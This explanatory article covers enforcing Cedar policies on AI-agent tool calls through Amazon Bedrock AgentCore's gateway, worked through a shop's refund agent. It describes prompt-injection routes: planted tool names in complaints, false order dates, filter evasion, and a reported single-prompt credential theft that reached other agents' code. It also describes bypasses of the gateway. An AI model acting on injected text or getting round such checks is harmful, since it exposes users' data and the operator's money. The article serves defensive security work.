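Analysis can detect some mistakes without knowing what the author wanted. In one AWS example, a refund policy requires a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", where the author meant "or". The analysis reports that the policy can never allow anything. In another, one policy permits gold customers' refunds under 100 dollars and a second forbids their refunds under 500, so the permit has no effect. AWS runs checks like these when a customer attaches policies to an agent's gateway.

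The shop's first policy, which capped the amount at 500 dollars and ignored the fee, passes nearly all of these checks. It allows some refunds and denies others, no second permit shadows it, and no forbid cancels it. The toolkit would report only that the policy set denies every order lookup, which is true but unrelated to the missing fee. Fixed checks cannot flag a refund of 5,500 dollars as too large, because the right limit depends on the shop.

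To catch it, someone has to write a reference policy that limits the total, and that policy can itself be wrong. The shop can then rerun the comparison after every edit, including edits by people who haven't considered delivery fees.

Comparing an old policy set with a new one takes less effort, because both already exist. In an AWS example, an update narrows an exception for limited-edition products in a discount policy. The tool classifies the new set as more permissive, even though the added condition makes it look stricter, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Comparing the shop's first refund policy with the repaired set would give "less permissive", and undoing the repair would give "more permissive". Someone still has to know which result the shop wanted.

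## Checking an agent's tool calls with Cedar

The shop's policies now rule out every refund above 500 dollars, but they apply only to requests that reach Cedar. Some software has to turn a language model's output into a Cedar request, send it to Cedar, and block the tool call if the decision is Deny. Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore does this at a gateway between the agent and its tools.

The service has changed considerably since AWS made it generally available in March 2026. AWS's *Policy Overview*, an early guide, lists date and time comparisons as unsupported, but policies can now read the current time. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls (InfoQ, 2026). AgentCore customers now write their policies in Dogwood, but AWS's *Policy authoring guide* says every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, so the shop can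 keep its Cedar policies.

### From tool descriptions to a schema

The shop first registers its tools with the gateway. Each tool comes with a description in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The description of the refund tool might contain this:

```
{ "name": "refund",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
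      "amount": { "type": "integer" },
      "fee":    { "type": "integer" } },
    "required": ["amount"] } }
```

AgentCore generates a Cedar schema from such descriptions. Each tool becomes an action, and its arguments become typed fields of `context.input`. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a string becomes a `String`, an integer a `Long`, a boolean a `Bool`, and a number with a fractional part a `Decimal`. Cedar (2025) publishes an open-source generator that works the same way and marks every argument outside the `required` list as optional. For the shop, the result is `amount: Long` and `fee?: Long`, the same types it would have written by hand.

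The tool's developer therefore affects which policies can be written. If the developer had declared both arguments as `number` to allow for cents, the arguments would have become decimals. Cedar can compare decimals but cannot add them, so no policy could have capped the total. Expressing the amounts in whole cents would avoid the problem.

AgentCore fixes the rest of the schema. The resource is always a gateway. The principal is either a signed-in user or an identity from IAM, AWS's own access-control system. Customers cannot add entity types, so the shop can no longer write `principal in Team::"support"`. It has to use tags, which are named values that AgentCore copies onto the user from the sign-in token. The permit becomes:

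```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("team") &&
  principal.getTag("team") == "support" &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

The ARN is AWS's unique identifier for the gateway. Someone at the shop has also corrected `<` to `<=`. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains the same error. Its stated requirement is refunds of 500 dollars or less, but its policy tests for less than 500.

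Tags have no hierarchy, so Maya no longer counts as a member of the support team just because her returns team belongs to it. The sign-in service has to write `support` into her token, or the permit will not match.

Size limits also affect the design. AgentCore stores and evaluates policies in a policy engine, which can hold 1,000 policies, according to AWS's *Limitations*. The policies for one resource can total at most 200 KB. Since the resource is the gateway, 1,000 policies on one gateway could average only 200 bytes each, which is shorter than the shop's permit. If the shop created one permit per customer complaint, it would run out of room after several hundred. The generated schema covers the tools of every gateway that shares the engine and can be up to 400 KB, twice the limit in the early guide.

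### One refund call

Maya's kettle customer is owed 40 dollars plus a 5-dollar delivery fee.

1. Maya signs in. The sign-in service issues a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed record of statements about her, which are called claims.
2. She types her request, and the model produces a call to the refund tool with an `amount` of 40 and a `fee` of 5.
3. The orchestrator sends the call to the gateway along with Maya's token.
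4. The gateway validates the token and builds a Cedar request.
5. The policy engine evaluates the policies. The permit is satisfied and the forbid is not, so the decision is Allow.
6. The gateway calls the refund tool and passes the result back to the agent.

The Cedar request in step 4 mixes data from several sources:

| Part of the request | Value for this refund | Where it comes from | Can the model change it? |
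|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | `maya-17` | the token's subject claim | no |
| Tags | `team` is `support` | other claims in the token | no |
| Action | `Shop___refund` | the tool name in the call | yes, by calling another tool |
| Resource | the shop's gateway | the gateway itself | no |
| `context.input` | `amount` 40, `fee` 5 | the arguments in the call | yes |
| `context.system.now` | the current time | AgentCore | no |

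If the model had requested 5,000 dollars, the forbid policy would have been satisfied, and the agent would have received an error message instead of running the refund tool. The model can read that message and then explain the refusal to Maya or try a different call.

An engine without policies denies every call, so a new gateway allows no tool calls until someone writes a permit. A broad permit removes this protection. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, starts with a permit that lets every authenticated user call every tool on the gateway, then forbids particular calls. If the shop did this, a gift-card tool added next month would immediately be open to every authenticated user.

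### Hiding tools that nobody could use

An agent normally begins by asking the gateway for a list of tools. AgentCore leaves out the tools that the policies would always deny to this user. At that point AgentCore has the user, the tool and the gateway but not the arguments for a tool call, so it relies on Cedar's ability to decide from partial data.

According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, a tool stays on the list if some call to it could be permitted. Maya's agent sees the refund tool because some refunds are allowed, although a call for 600 dollars will fail. It doesn't see the gift-card tool, which no policy permits. An agent working for someone in the warehouse sees neither tool.

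A model can still try to call a hidden tool. A customer can write the gift-card tool's name in a complaint, and a model that reads the name can produce a call to it. AWS's claim that hiding tools removes a whole class of risk, because a model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists, is therefore too strong. The gateway would deny the call because it checks every call, whether or not the tool was listed. Hiding tools prevents some failed calls and leaves the model fewer wrong tools to choose, but the gateway's check provides the security.

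### Attaching a policy, and overriding the analysis

When somebody creates or changes a policy, AgentCore validates it against the schema of every gateway that uses the engine. A policy that names a nonexistent tool fails this check. By default, AgentCore also runs Cedar's policy analysis on the new policy together with all the existing ones. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, the analysis checks for policies that are overly permissive, overly restrictive or ineffective. Any finding blocks the new policy.

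The author can override the findings, but not the schema checks, by setting the validation mode to `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether the analysis still runs in this mode. The guide states that only the schema checks run, whereas AWS's *CreatePolicy* states that the analysis runs but cannot block the policy. Either way, a policy with findings can take effect, so an active policy has not necessarily passed the analysis. AWS recommends the strict mode for production.

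### Trying out a policy

AgentCore has two log-only switches. One is on the connection between a gateway and its policy engine. In `ENFORCE` mode, the gateway acts on the engine's decisions. In `LOG_ONLY` mode, it records them but lets every call through, including any over the shop's 500-dollar limit.

The other switch applies to a single policy. A log-only policy has no effect on decisions, while active policies work as usual. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends watching a metric that counts the requests whose decision the policy would have changed. If the count stays at zero, activating the policy should not block the kind of traffic the shop has now. A forbid policy meant to stop a rare attack would also show zero until the attack came, so a low count is no reason to drop it.

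The metric also evaluates each log-only policy separately, alongside only the active policies, so its counts don't show what two log-only policies would do together. Suppose the shop wants to let support workers issue store credit, and tests a permit for it and a forbid for amounts over 200 dollars at the same time. The permit's count includes a request for 5,000 dollars, because the forbid isn't active. The forbid's count stays at zero, because without an active permit Cedar already denies all store credit.

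### Other agent software that uses Cedar

Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes a check inside the agent program rather than at a gateway. Before each tool call, Strands builds a Cedar request from the user's identity, the tool's name and the arguments, and denies the call if no permit policy matches. Strands also denies the call if evaluating a policy fails, whereas Cedar itself would skip that policy. Developers can weaken the check with an option called `proceed`, which lets the tool call go ahead when their own code for finding the user's identity fails.

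TrueFoundry's AI gateway supports Cedar policies for MCP tool calls, with default deny and conditions on users, teams and tool arguments. Agentic Community publishes an open-source gateway that can enforce Cedar policies when a request arrives and can store its policies in AgentCore. Developers can also build their own gateway with Cedar's schema generator, which, unlike AgentCore, lets them choose the entity types for users and resources.

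### A guarantee for any model

A gateway like this supports a guarantee that every tool call that runs has satisfied at least one permit policy and no forbid policy, whatever text the model produces.

If the refund tool ran, Cedar must have returned Allow, because the gateway runs a tool only on that decision. Cedar returns Allow only when at least one permit policy is satisfied and no forbid policy is. This is true regardless of how the developers trained the model or what the model had read, so it also holds for a confused model, a model that follows an attacker's instructions, and a program that produces random text.

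Policy analysis makes this more useful. The SMT solver can prove that the shop's policies allow no refund totaling more than 500 dollars, for any arguments the model could write that fit the schema. Together, the two results imply that no single refund call through the gateway can pay out more than 500 dollars. Testing the agent against a thousand malicious complaints could not establish this, because a different complaint might still succeed.

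The guarantee covers only one call at a time, so two refunds of 300 dollars each can both go through. A permitted call can still be unwise. For the guarantee to hold, the shop itself has to ensure that every effect goes through the gateway, the identity data is true, the call that runs is the one Cedar checked, and the engine evaluates policies as Cedar specifies.

### Effects that do not pass the gateway

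AWS's claim covers only tool traffic that the gateway handles. If the agent has a tool for running code and the payment provider's password is in a file on the same machine, the model could write a program that contacts the provider directly, and Cedar would never receive a request. The refund function might also accept calls from any program in the shop's AWS account. The remedy is to give only the gateway credentials that the refund tool accepts.

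AgentCore evaluates policies only for tools. An MCP server can also offer prompts, which are prepared instructions, and resources, which are documents or data that an agent can read. AgentCore always allows both. If the shop published its customers' bank details as an MCP resource, no forbid policy could protect them, so the shop should offer them through a tool instead.

A check inside the agent program, such as the one in Strands, only covers tool calls made through the program's normal mechanism. Other code in the same program can bypass the check by calling the refund function directly. A gateway on another machine is harder to bypass, which matters especially if the agent can execute code.

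Some effects involve no tool. An agent that writes to customers can promise one of them a 5,000-dollar refund, and the shop may have to argue about that promise later.

### Whose identity it is

The signature on Maya's token establishes who issued it, but not whether its claims are correct. In an AWS example, a function runs at sign-in, reads the user's department from the company's directory and copies it into the token. If the directory is wrong, the claim is wrong too. If Maya transfers to the warehouse department after lunch, her morning token still lists her as support until it expires or she signs in again.

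The function also writes an empty string if the directory has no department for somebody. This is harmless in a permit that requires `support`, because the empty string doesn't match, but missing data can grant access when a policy relies on a forbid. In the AWS article that starts with a permit for everyone, only adjusters and administrators are meant to see a summary of insurance claims. The policy forbids the summary to users whose group tag contains `policyholders`, so a signed-in user without any group tag can read it. A permit that named adjusters and administrators would have kept that user out.

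The shop also has to decide whose token the agent uses. One of AWS's refund policies permits a user called `refund-agent`. If the shop's agent signed in under an account like that, the token's claims would be true, but every refund would have the same principal, so no policy could distinguish Maya from a trainee.

### The call that runs

In AgentCore, the shop can add a request interceptor, a function that may change a call on its way through the gateway. The gateway runs the interceptor before Cedar, so Cedar evaluates the changed call, and the tool receives that same call. If the interceptor ran after Cedar, it could change a refund that Cedar had already approved.

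After a call passes the gateway, the tool can still do something other than what Cedar checked. For example, it may add a standard delivery fee, or retry a payment after a timeout and pay twice on one decision.

The meaning of an argument can also change while its type stays the same. Suppose a shop caps refunds at 50,000 when the tool counts in cents, and a new version of the tool counts in dollars. The argument is still an integer, so the schema doesn't change and every policy still validates, but the limit has risen from $500 to $50,000. Whoever changes a tool has to reread the policies that mention it.

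### The engine behind the gateway

Proofs about a model of Cedar and tests of its Rust code support the claim that Cedar applies its rules correctly. In AgentCore, this support covers only the Cedar part of a policy, not Dogwood's additional clauses, which refer to earlier calls or outside signals. One kind of clause compares a content filter's score with a threshold, for example to block a probable prompt attack. The comparison is exact, but the score comes from a classifier, and an attacker can look for wording that scores low. Such a clause is still useful as an extra forbid rule, since it can only remove permissions.

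The guarantee also doesn't stop Cedar from skipping a forbid because of an error. The shop's range checks prevent an overflow, but a fee sent as text would still cause an error in the forbid. AWS's description of AgentCore's decision algorithm covers matching policies but doesn't mention errors, so the shop should send its gateway a refund call with a text fee and see what happens. It can also repeat the limit on the total in the permit.

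### An order date that the model supplies

Even when all four premises hold, a policy may test the wrong thing. To show that the order of policies doesn't matter, AWS gives a forbid on refunds for old orders, with this condition:

```
context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) < context.system.now
```

The policy adds 90 days to the order date and checks whether the result is in the past. AWS concludes that Cedar will deny any refund more than 90 days after the order date, but the model writes `orderDate` as a tool argument, so a wrong date could let a late refund pass this check.

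On 7 October, a customer asks for a refund on a kettle she ordered on 9 March, 212 days earlier. With the true date, the 90 days ended on 7 June, the forbid is satisfied, and Cedar denies the refund. But if the customer's email gives the order date as 03/09/2026, in the American style, and the model reads this as 3 September, the 90 days end on 2 December. The forbid isn't satisfied, and if a permit covers the amount, the customer gets the refund. She could get the same result by claiming in the complaint form that she ordered the kettle last month. In both cases the token is genuine, the call passes the gateway, and Cedar evaluates the policy correctly.

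The limit on `amount` doesn't have this weakness, even though the model writes that argument too, because the refund tool pays whatever `amount` contains. If the model writes 300 where it should have written 3,000, the customer receives 300, which is within the limit. A false `orderDate`, however, changes only the value Cedar checks, and the kettle is still seven months old.

AWS's other examples contain both kinds of argument. In its rule for bulk discounts, the customer's tier comes from the token, while the order quantity and the list of product types come from the model. The rule excludes limited-edition products, but if the discount tool applies to an existing order, a model that leaves `limited_edition` off the list still gets the discount.

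The 90-day rule would probably fail validation if it were copied into AgentCore unchanged. AgentCore's documented type conversions don't produce dates, so `orderDate` would be a string, which has no `offset` method. The rule also doesn't restrict the resource, and AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* says that AgentCore rejects this in policies that name a specific action. Fixing both problems would make the rule valid, but the model would still supply the date.

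### Taking the date from the shop's records

AgentCore allows only gateways as resources, so the order's date cannot come from the entity store and has to travel with the arguments. The interceptor can put it there:

1. The refund tool gets a new required argument, `order`, and an optional one, `orderAgeDays`.
2. The model calls the tool with an order number, an amount and a fee.
3. The interceptor looks up the order in the shop's database, computes its age in days, and writes the result into `orderAgeDays`, replacing anything the model put there.
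4. Cedar evaluates the changed call.
5. If the decision is Allow, the refund tool receives the same changed call and refunds that order.

The age is a whole number, which the generated schema can express. The policy is:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
unless {
  context.input has orderAgeDays &&
  context.input.orderAgeDays >= 0 &&
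  context.input.orderAgeDays <= 90
};
```

If the age is missing, the exception is false and the forbid blocks the refund. AWS's article uses the same pattern for a data-residency rule. An interceptor looks up the user's region and writes it into the arguments, and Cedar then decides which insurance records the user may read.

The interceptor has to overwrite the field every time. If it filled in the age only when the field was empty, the model could write `orderAgeDays: 1` and the interceptor would leave that value in place. When the lookup fails, the interceptor should reject the call rather than substitute a default. In AWS's demonstration, a user who is missing from the table gets the region `UNKNOWN`, so a forbid policy that tested only for `EU` would not apply to that user.

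The model still chooses the order number, but a wrong value does less harm here. If the model gives the number of the wrong recent order, the interceptor looks up that order's true age, and the tool refunds that order. Somebody may get a refund they didn't ask for, but no order older than 90 days gets one. This works only if the tool also takes the customer's bank account from the order, because otherwise the model could combine a recent order with any account. The interceptor can also supply the order's price, so that a policy can block a 400-dollar refund on a 40-dollar kettle.

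The repair adds ordinary, unproved code to what the shop has to trust. It can also fail silently. If someone removes the interceptor, the policy still validates and Cedar still gives decisions, but the policy's condition again uses the value supplied by the model. A regular test would catch this by requesting a refund on an order from last year with `orderAgeDays` set to 1 and checking that the gateway denies it.

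In AgentCore, the looked-up age also sits in `context.input` next to the model's arguments, so someone reading the policy can't tell which fields to trust. Strands and Cedar's schema generator both allow a separate `context.session` for data from the application. An AgentCore customer can get part of that benefit from a naming rule, such as a `verified_` prefix on every field the interceptor writes.

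There are other ways to get a reliable date. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), AWS's temporal policies, which can refer to earlier calls in a session, can prevent an agent from making up data between one tool call and the next. Alternatively, the refund tool could look up the order itself and refuse the refund if the order is too old. This is the least work for a shop with one refund tool, but it puts the 90-day rule back into the tool's code, which policy analysis does not cover.

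## Policies that are valid and still wrong

The rule against refunds after 90 days was what the shop wanted, and it failed only because the model could supply a false date. Policies can also be wrong in other ways and still pass both the validator and policy analysis.

A policy set is wrong if it is too permissive, allowing calls that the people who run the shop would reject, or too strict, denying calls they would accept. It can be both at once. For example, a permit whose only limit is `context.input.amount < 500` denies a 500-dollar refund with no delivery fee and allows a 499-dollar refund with a 5,000-dollar fee.

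Two more faults deserve separate names because different checks catch them. A policy never applies if no real request can satisfy it. And a rule can be right while the data it reads are wrong. In this table, "built-in analysis" means the checks that run without the customer stating what the policies should do:

| Fault | Validator | Built-in analysis | Comparison with the old version | Test requests | Logs of real calls |
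|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too permissive | no | only in extreme cases, such as a policy that allows everything | reports that access grew | yes, if someone tries a call that should fail | only if such a call occurs and a person recognises it as wrong |
| Too strict | no | only in extreme cases, such as a policy set that allows nothing | reports that access shrank | yes, if someone tries a call that should succeed | yes, as denied calls |
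| Never applies | if the schema rules the condition out | if the condition contradicts itself | may report "equivalent" when someone adds the policy | yes | as a policy that never matches |
| Right rule, wrong data | no | no | no | only if the test uses real accounts and records | only if a person checks the data against another source |

People are more likely to report rules that are too strict than rules that are too permissive. Maya will complain if she cannot refund a broken kettle, but a customer who receives $5,000 too much has little reason to.

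Checks that look only at policies can't catch wrong data. Suppose the company directory mistakenly lists Tom, a temporary warehouse worker, as a member of the support team. The permit then lets Tom issue refunds, exactly as written. The solver considers every possible user, including users with Tom's tag, but it can't determine who should have that tag. Someone has to check the list of support workers to find the mistake.

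### Rules that never apply

The validator detects conditions that the schema makes impossible, and it also warns about strings that mix scripts. Cedar's example is the letter "a", whose Latin and Cyrillic forms can look identical on screen. If someone pastes `"support"` into the permit from a document in which the "o" is Cyrillic, the comparison with Maya's tag is always false.

Tags in AgentCore are harder to check, because AWS does not let customers declare them as attributes. Any string can therefore serve as a tag name. Suppose the shop wants to stop trainees from issuing refunds, and the token contains a claim called `role`:

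```
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("roel") &&
  principal.getTag("roel") == "trainee"
};
```

No user has a tag called `roel`, so this forbid blocks nobody. If the author had misspelt the name in only one of the two lines, the validator would have rejected the policy for reading a tag without first testing that it exists. With the same mistake in both lines, the policy is valid. Policy analysis doesn't catch the mistake either, because the solver also considers hypothetical users who have a `roel` tag, and the forbid blocks them. A comparison with the old policy set reports "less permissive", as the author would expect.

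One test with a trainee's account exposes the mistake, and the logs might too. AWS also counts how often a log-only policy matches, and a count of zero would be suspicious after a month in which trainees tried to issue refunds. The same misspelling in the shop's permit would stop all refunds, and Maya would report it the same morning.

A policy can also stop applying without anyone editing it. Suppose the shop had written its limit in a `when` clause, as `context.input has fee && context.input.amount + context.input.fee > 500`, and the tool's developer then renamed `fee` to `delivery_fee`. The `has` test would be false for every call, so the limit on the total would never apply. The shop's actual forbid policy puts the `has` test in an `unless` clause, so the renaming would block every refund instead.

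Cedar's documentation strongly recommends reviewing policies after a schema change, and validating this policy again would produce a warning that it can never apply. AWS's AgentCore runs its schema checks when a policy is created or updated, so it is safer to resubmit the policies whenever a tool's arguments change.

### 5,000 instead of 500

Now suppose that the person who wrote the shop's limit typed one zero too many and copied the number everywhere the limit appears. The permit tests `context.input.amount <= 5000`, and the forbid is:

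```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
unless {
  context.input has fee &&
  context.input.amount >= 0 && context.input.amount <= 5000 &&
  context.input.fee >= 0 && context.input.fee <= 5000 &&
  context.input.amount + context.input.fee <= 5000
};
```

The validator accepts this because 5000, like 500, is a whole number. The policy checks that the fee is present and keeps the sum from overflowing, so it never fails on a request that fits the schema.

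PolicyLayer's *policy_generation_list_assets*, a third-party page about one of AgentCore's tools, lists the findings that AgentCore can attach to a policy it has generated. Three concern translation and the schema. The other four are `ALLOW_ALL`, `ALLOW_NONE`, `DENY_ALL` and `DENY_NONE`, and judging by their names, none applies here. The permit allows a refund of 40 dollars and the forbid blocks one of 6,000, but neither policy covers both. AWS's checks for conflicts and redundant policies find nothing either, because the permit and the forbid are as consistent with each other as they were at 500.

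These checks would give the same results for any limit from $1 to about $4.6 quintillion. Above that, the sum of two permitted numbers can exceed Cedar's largest integer, which the check for evaluation errors would report.

If the shop's earlier policy had a 500-dollar limit, the comparison reports the new one as "more permissive". The result would be the same if the managers had meant to raise the limit to 5,000, or had raised it only to 501. In the example AWS published, the output is only a single status for each action. If the first version already had the 5,000-dollar limit, it can only be compared with an empty policy set, and every working permit is more permissive than that.

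The shop can also use the solver to find the limit its policies actually enforce. It writes a reference policy that permits refunds up to a total of N, with range checks, and runs the implies analysis to see whether the real policies stay within it. The smallest N that passes is the real limit. A binary search between 0 and 10,000 needs 14 runs, which should take about a second at the speeds Torlak measured. The result is 5,000, which a manager can recognise as wrong without reading Cedar.

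Test requests can also find the error if the tester picks the right amounts. A test that expects Allow at 40 dollars and Deny at 10,000 passes for every limit from 40 to 9,999. One that expects Allow at 500 and Deny at 501 passes only when the limit is 500. The tester has to take those amounts from the managers' decision, because someone who reads the policy first will test 5,000 and 5,001.

Logs can expose a wrong limit only if they include a request that the right limit would treat differently. In log-only mode, a forbid with a limit of 5,000 and one with a limit of 500 give identical counts until someone requests a total between 501 and 5,000. If one refund request in a thousand falls in that range, there is about a 61 percent chance that 500 requests will include none. Once the policy with the 5,000 limit is active, the log shows a 3,000-dollar refund as an ordinary allowed call.

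AWS recommends choosing the score at which a content filter blocks a prompt by labelling sample prompts as benign or malicious and checking each possible threshold against the labels. The shop could choose its refund limit the same way, using past refunds. If a manager marks one 620-dollar refund as one the agent should never have issued, that label alone rules out a limit of 5,000 dollars.

### "$500 or less"

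AWS made a smaller mistake of the same type in *Understanding Cedar policies*, where it wrote `<` for "$500 or less". As of April 2026, a sentence below the policy described it as allowing refunds of less than 500 dollars.

That sentence describes the policy accurately, so a reviewer who compared the two would find no discrepancy. Only someone who went back to the list of requirements would notice the mistake.

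If a customer copied this example, AgentCore would probably reject it for an unrelated reason. The policy names the tool's action with two underscores, as `RefundTool__process_refund`, while the examples for AWS's starter toolkit use three. The customer would get a message about an unknown action, add the third underscore, and then have a valid policy with the wrong limit.

The requirement itself seems to change on another page of the guide. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* restates "the refund policy from the previous section" in English and says the amount must be less than 500 dollars. The English now agrees with the Cedar, so a customer who started from this page would have no sign that the policy was meant to allow refunds of exactly 500 dollars.

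The mistake does little damage, since it only blocks refunds of one amount. But it was made by people at AWS who know Cedar well, in a policy a few lines long, directly below the requirement.

### Who checks the property?

These cases support a general objection to verifying policies, which is that verification only moves the problem:

1. Policy analysis needs a property to check, such as "no refund exceeds 500 dollars in total".
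2. Someone has to write the property, and that person works from the same unwritten intent as the author of the policies.
3. The property can therefore be wrong in the same ways. If the author believes that the limit is 5,000, the reference policy will contain 5,000 too, and the analysis will report that the policies satisfy it.
4. Checking the property would take a further property, which could also be wrong.

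It seems correct that no proof can certify a policy against an intent that exists only in people's heads. Cedar's security documentation reflects this limit by making users responsible for writing correct policies. Whether verification is still worthwhile depends on how likely the property being checked is to be wrong, and on whether it would be wrong in the same way as the policies.

One reply is that a few broad prohibitions are easier to get right than many detailed grants. The property being proved doesn't need to contain the exact limit. A proof that no refund call ever pays out more than 1,000 dollars would rule out the limit with the extra zero, though not a limit of 600. Managers could agree on the 1,000-dollar figure quickly, and it could stay the same through years of changes to the policies beneath it.

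Some prohibitions have no details to mistype. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an emergency shutdown consisting only of `forbid(principal, action, resource);`. For IAM, AWS offers a ready-made check that a policy does not make a resource public. AWS can write this check in advance because nearly everyone with private data wants the same thing.

But a prohibition with a condition can be wrong like any other rule. To show why forbids are useful, the natural-language page gives an example that permits all users to view a model's results, then forbids it when `context.input.sensitivity == "high"`. The page says this always blocks high-sensitivity results. However, Cedar compares strings exactly, so a call with `"High"` or `"HIGH"` does not match the forbid, and if the tool ignores case, the user gets the results. Another example on the page avoids this by permitting viewing only when the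 sensitivity is low or medium, so an unexpected value would match no permit.

Prohibitions also don't rule out policies that are too strict. An empty policy set satisfies every prohibition. The shop therefore needs to specify some calls that must succeed, such as Maya's 45-dollar refund for the kettle.

A policy and the property it is checked against rarely share an error if different people write them and their mistakes are independent. Suppose each person gets a limit wrong 2 percent of the time. Both would then be wrong 0.04 percent of the time, and usually not in the same way. But if half of the policy author's mistakes come from a memo that both people relied on, both are wrong about 1 percent of the time, 25 times as often.

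Statements by one author are even less independent. The consultancy Xebia published an example with one tool for expenses "up to $50" and another for expenses from $50 to $200. The permit for the first tool requires an amount under $50, and a forbid blocks amounts of $50 or more. Checking the two against each other finds no conflict, yet both exclude an expense of exactly $50, which the description includes. This may have been deliberate, since the description assigns $50 to both tools, in which case the error is in the description.

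The shop's policies contain the limit four times, once in the permit and three times in the forbid. If the author had mistyped only the permit's copy, the forbid would still have capped the total at 500. A mistake only in the limit on the sum would have allowed a total of at most 1,000, because the amount and the fee each have their own cap. Copying the wrong number into all four places removed that protection. A property gives the most protection when someone else writes it from the original requirement and in a different form, such as a list of calls with the expected decisions.

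The remaining reply is that counterexamples make people notice what they had overlooked. A manager who would never spot a missing `fee` in a policy will object to a refund of 5,500 dollars. A counterexample can also help people decide what they intend. Perhaps nobody at the shop had decided whether the delivery fee counts towards the 500 dollars until the solver produced a refund in which it mattered.

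The example has to be one that a person will react to, but solvers don't choose examples on that basis. If a solver is asked for an example refund that the policy with a 5,000 limit allows and the policy with a 500 limit denies, it might return 4,999, but it might as easily return 501, which looks like a rounding issue.

Examples from real traffic are easier to judge. AWS's preview service Greenlight shows which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). If the limit were mistyped as 5,000, the list would contain only refunds above 5,000. A reviewer would have to notice that the 620-dollar refund was missing, and a missing entry is harder to spot than a wrong one. Greenlight can also propose rule changes from the agent's recent activity, for people to approve.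 That activity can include refunds the agent should not have made, so it is poor evidence of what the shop wants.

None of the replies defeats the objection for a shop with two policies. Its property, refunds up to a total of 500 dollars, is about as long as the forbid it is meant to check, and reading the forbid carefully would do almost as well. A property is more useful when the shop has 300 policies by a dozen authors. Nobody can hold them all in mind, but one person can still judge whether "no call pays out more than 1,000 dollars" is right, and the solver can repeat the comparison after every edit.

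### Agents with more access than they need

AWS's own defaults for agents have granted excess access. AgentCore runs each agent under an IAM role, a set of permissions for AWS services. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found that AgentCore's starter toolkit generated roles whose permissions covered the whole AWS account. According to *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, an article by the security vendor SecureW2, any agent with such a role could read and alter every other agent's memory, invoke other agents and access all the stored container images, which hold the agents' software.

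Researchers at Zenity Labs showed how an attacker could use a role like this. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that a single prompt could make an agent send a request to the internal AWS service that issues its temporary credentials. An attacker could then use those credentials to list the other agents in the same account and region, download their container images, inspect their source code and read users' conversations. Zenity reported this to AWS in December 2025. By February 2026 AWS had switched AgentCore to a safer version of the credential service, but the excessive permissions remained until at least September.

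A verified engine would not have helped here. AWS's IAM engine, which AWS proved equivalent to a specification, had been in production since early 2024. It presumably allowed requests made with such credentials, and correctly, because the roles granted the access. Cedar policies at the shop's gateway would not have helped either, since an attacker with stolen credentials contacts AWS's services directly.

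Policy analysis could have helped if a reviewer had used IAM's check that a policy does not grant specified access to test whether the role reached other agents' memory. The ready-made check for public access would have passed, because the roles were open only to one account. Without the more specific check, a role with account-wide access passes as valid, just as a narrow one does.

The overly broad roles came from AWS's own setup software, so any account that accepted the defaults could have the same excess permissions. Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout says in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) that customers who get their infrastructure, agent software and security controls from one provider still need ways to test whether the controls work as intended.

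Neither finding measures how much of their access ordinary agents use, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) judged that four of the 11 attacks on AI agents they examined involved a breach of least privilege. But they picked the attacks to illustrate different weaknesses, so that figure doesn't show how common such breaches are either.

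According to Observer, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should at most inherit that employee's permissions. If the shop also kept Maya's own permissions in Cedar, it could use the implies analysis to check that her agent's policies allow nothing that hers deny. This limit would stop the agent from reading other agents' memory, unless Maya could do that herself. It would not stop the agent from changing a customer's bank details, which she is allowed to do. Garman expects many jobs to call for narrower access.

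How narrow an agent's access should be depends on the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and needs nothing else in GitLab. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different access. By this standard, even the shop's repaired policies are too permissive. Maya's kettle refund is 45 dollars on one order, but the policies allow 500 on any recent order.

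Christodorescu and colleagues therefore want policy languages that a program can analyze, so that people can tell how each new policy changes an agent's overall privilege. Cedar can already do part of this by comparing policy sets. But nobody at the shop can write a new policy for every refund, so a language model would have to draft them.

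## Policies written by language models

A permit that covers only Maya's kettle refund would name one order and cap the payment at 45 dollars. Language models already draft broader policies than that. AgentCore lets an administrator describe in English which tools the agent may call and under what conditions, and a model turns the description into Cedar. AWS describes this as a loop:

1. The model translates the description into Cedar.
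2. The service validates the draft against the schema that it generated from the tool descriptions.
3. If the draft is valid, an SMT solver looks for policies that allow or deny everything and for conditions that no request can meet.
4. The model uses any findings to correct the draft.

### Errors that the loop removes

Suppose the shop's manager types "Support workers may issue refunds of up to 500 dollars, including the delivery fee". Here are four conditions that a model might write:

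| Condition in the draft | Result |
|---|---|
| `principal in Team::"support"` | The validator rejects it because AgentCore's schema has no teams. |
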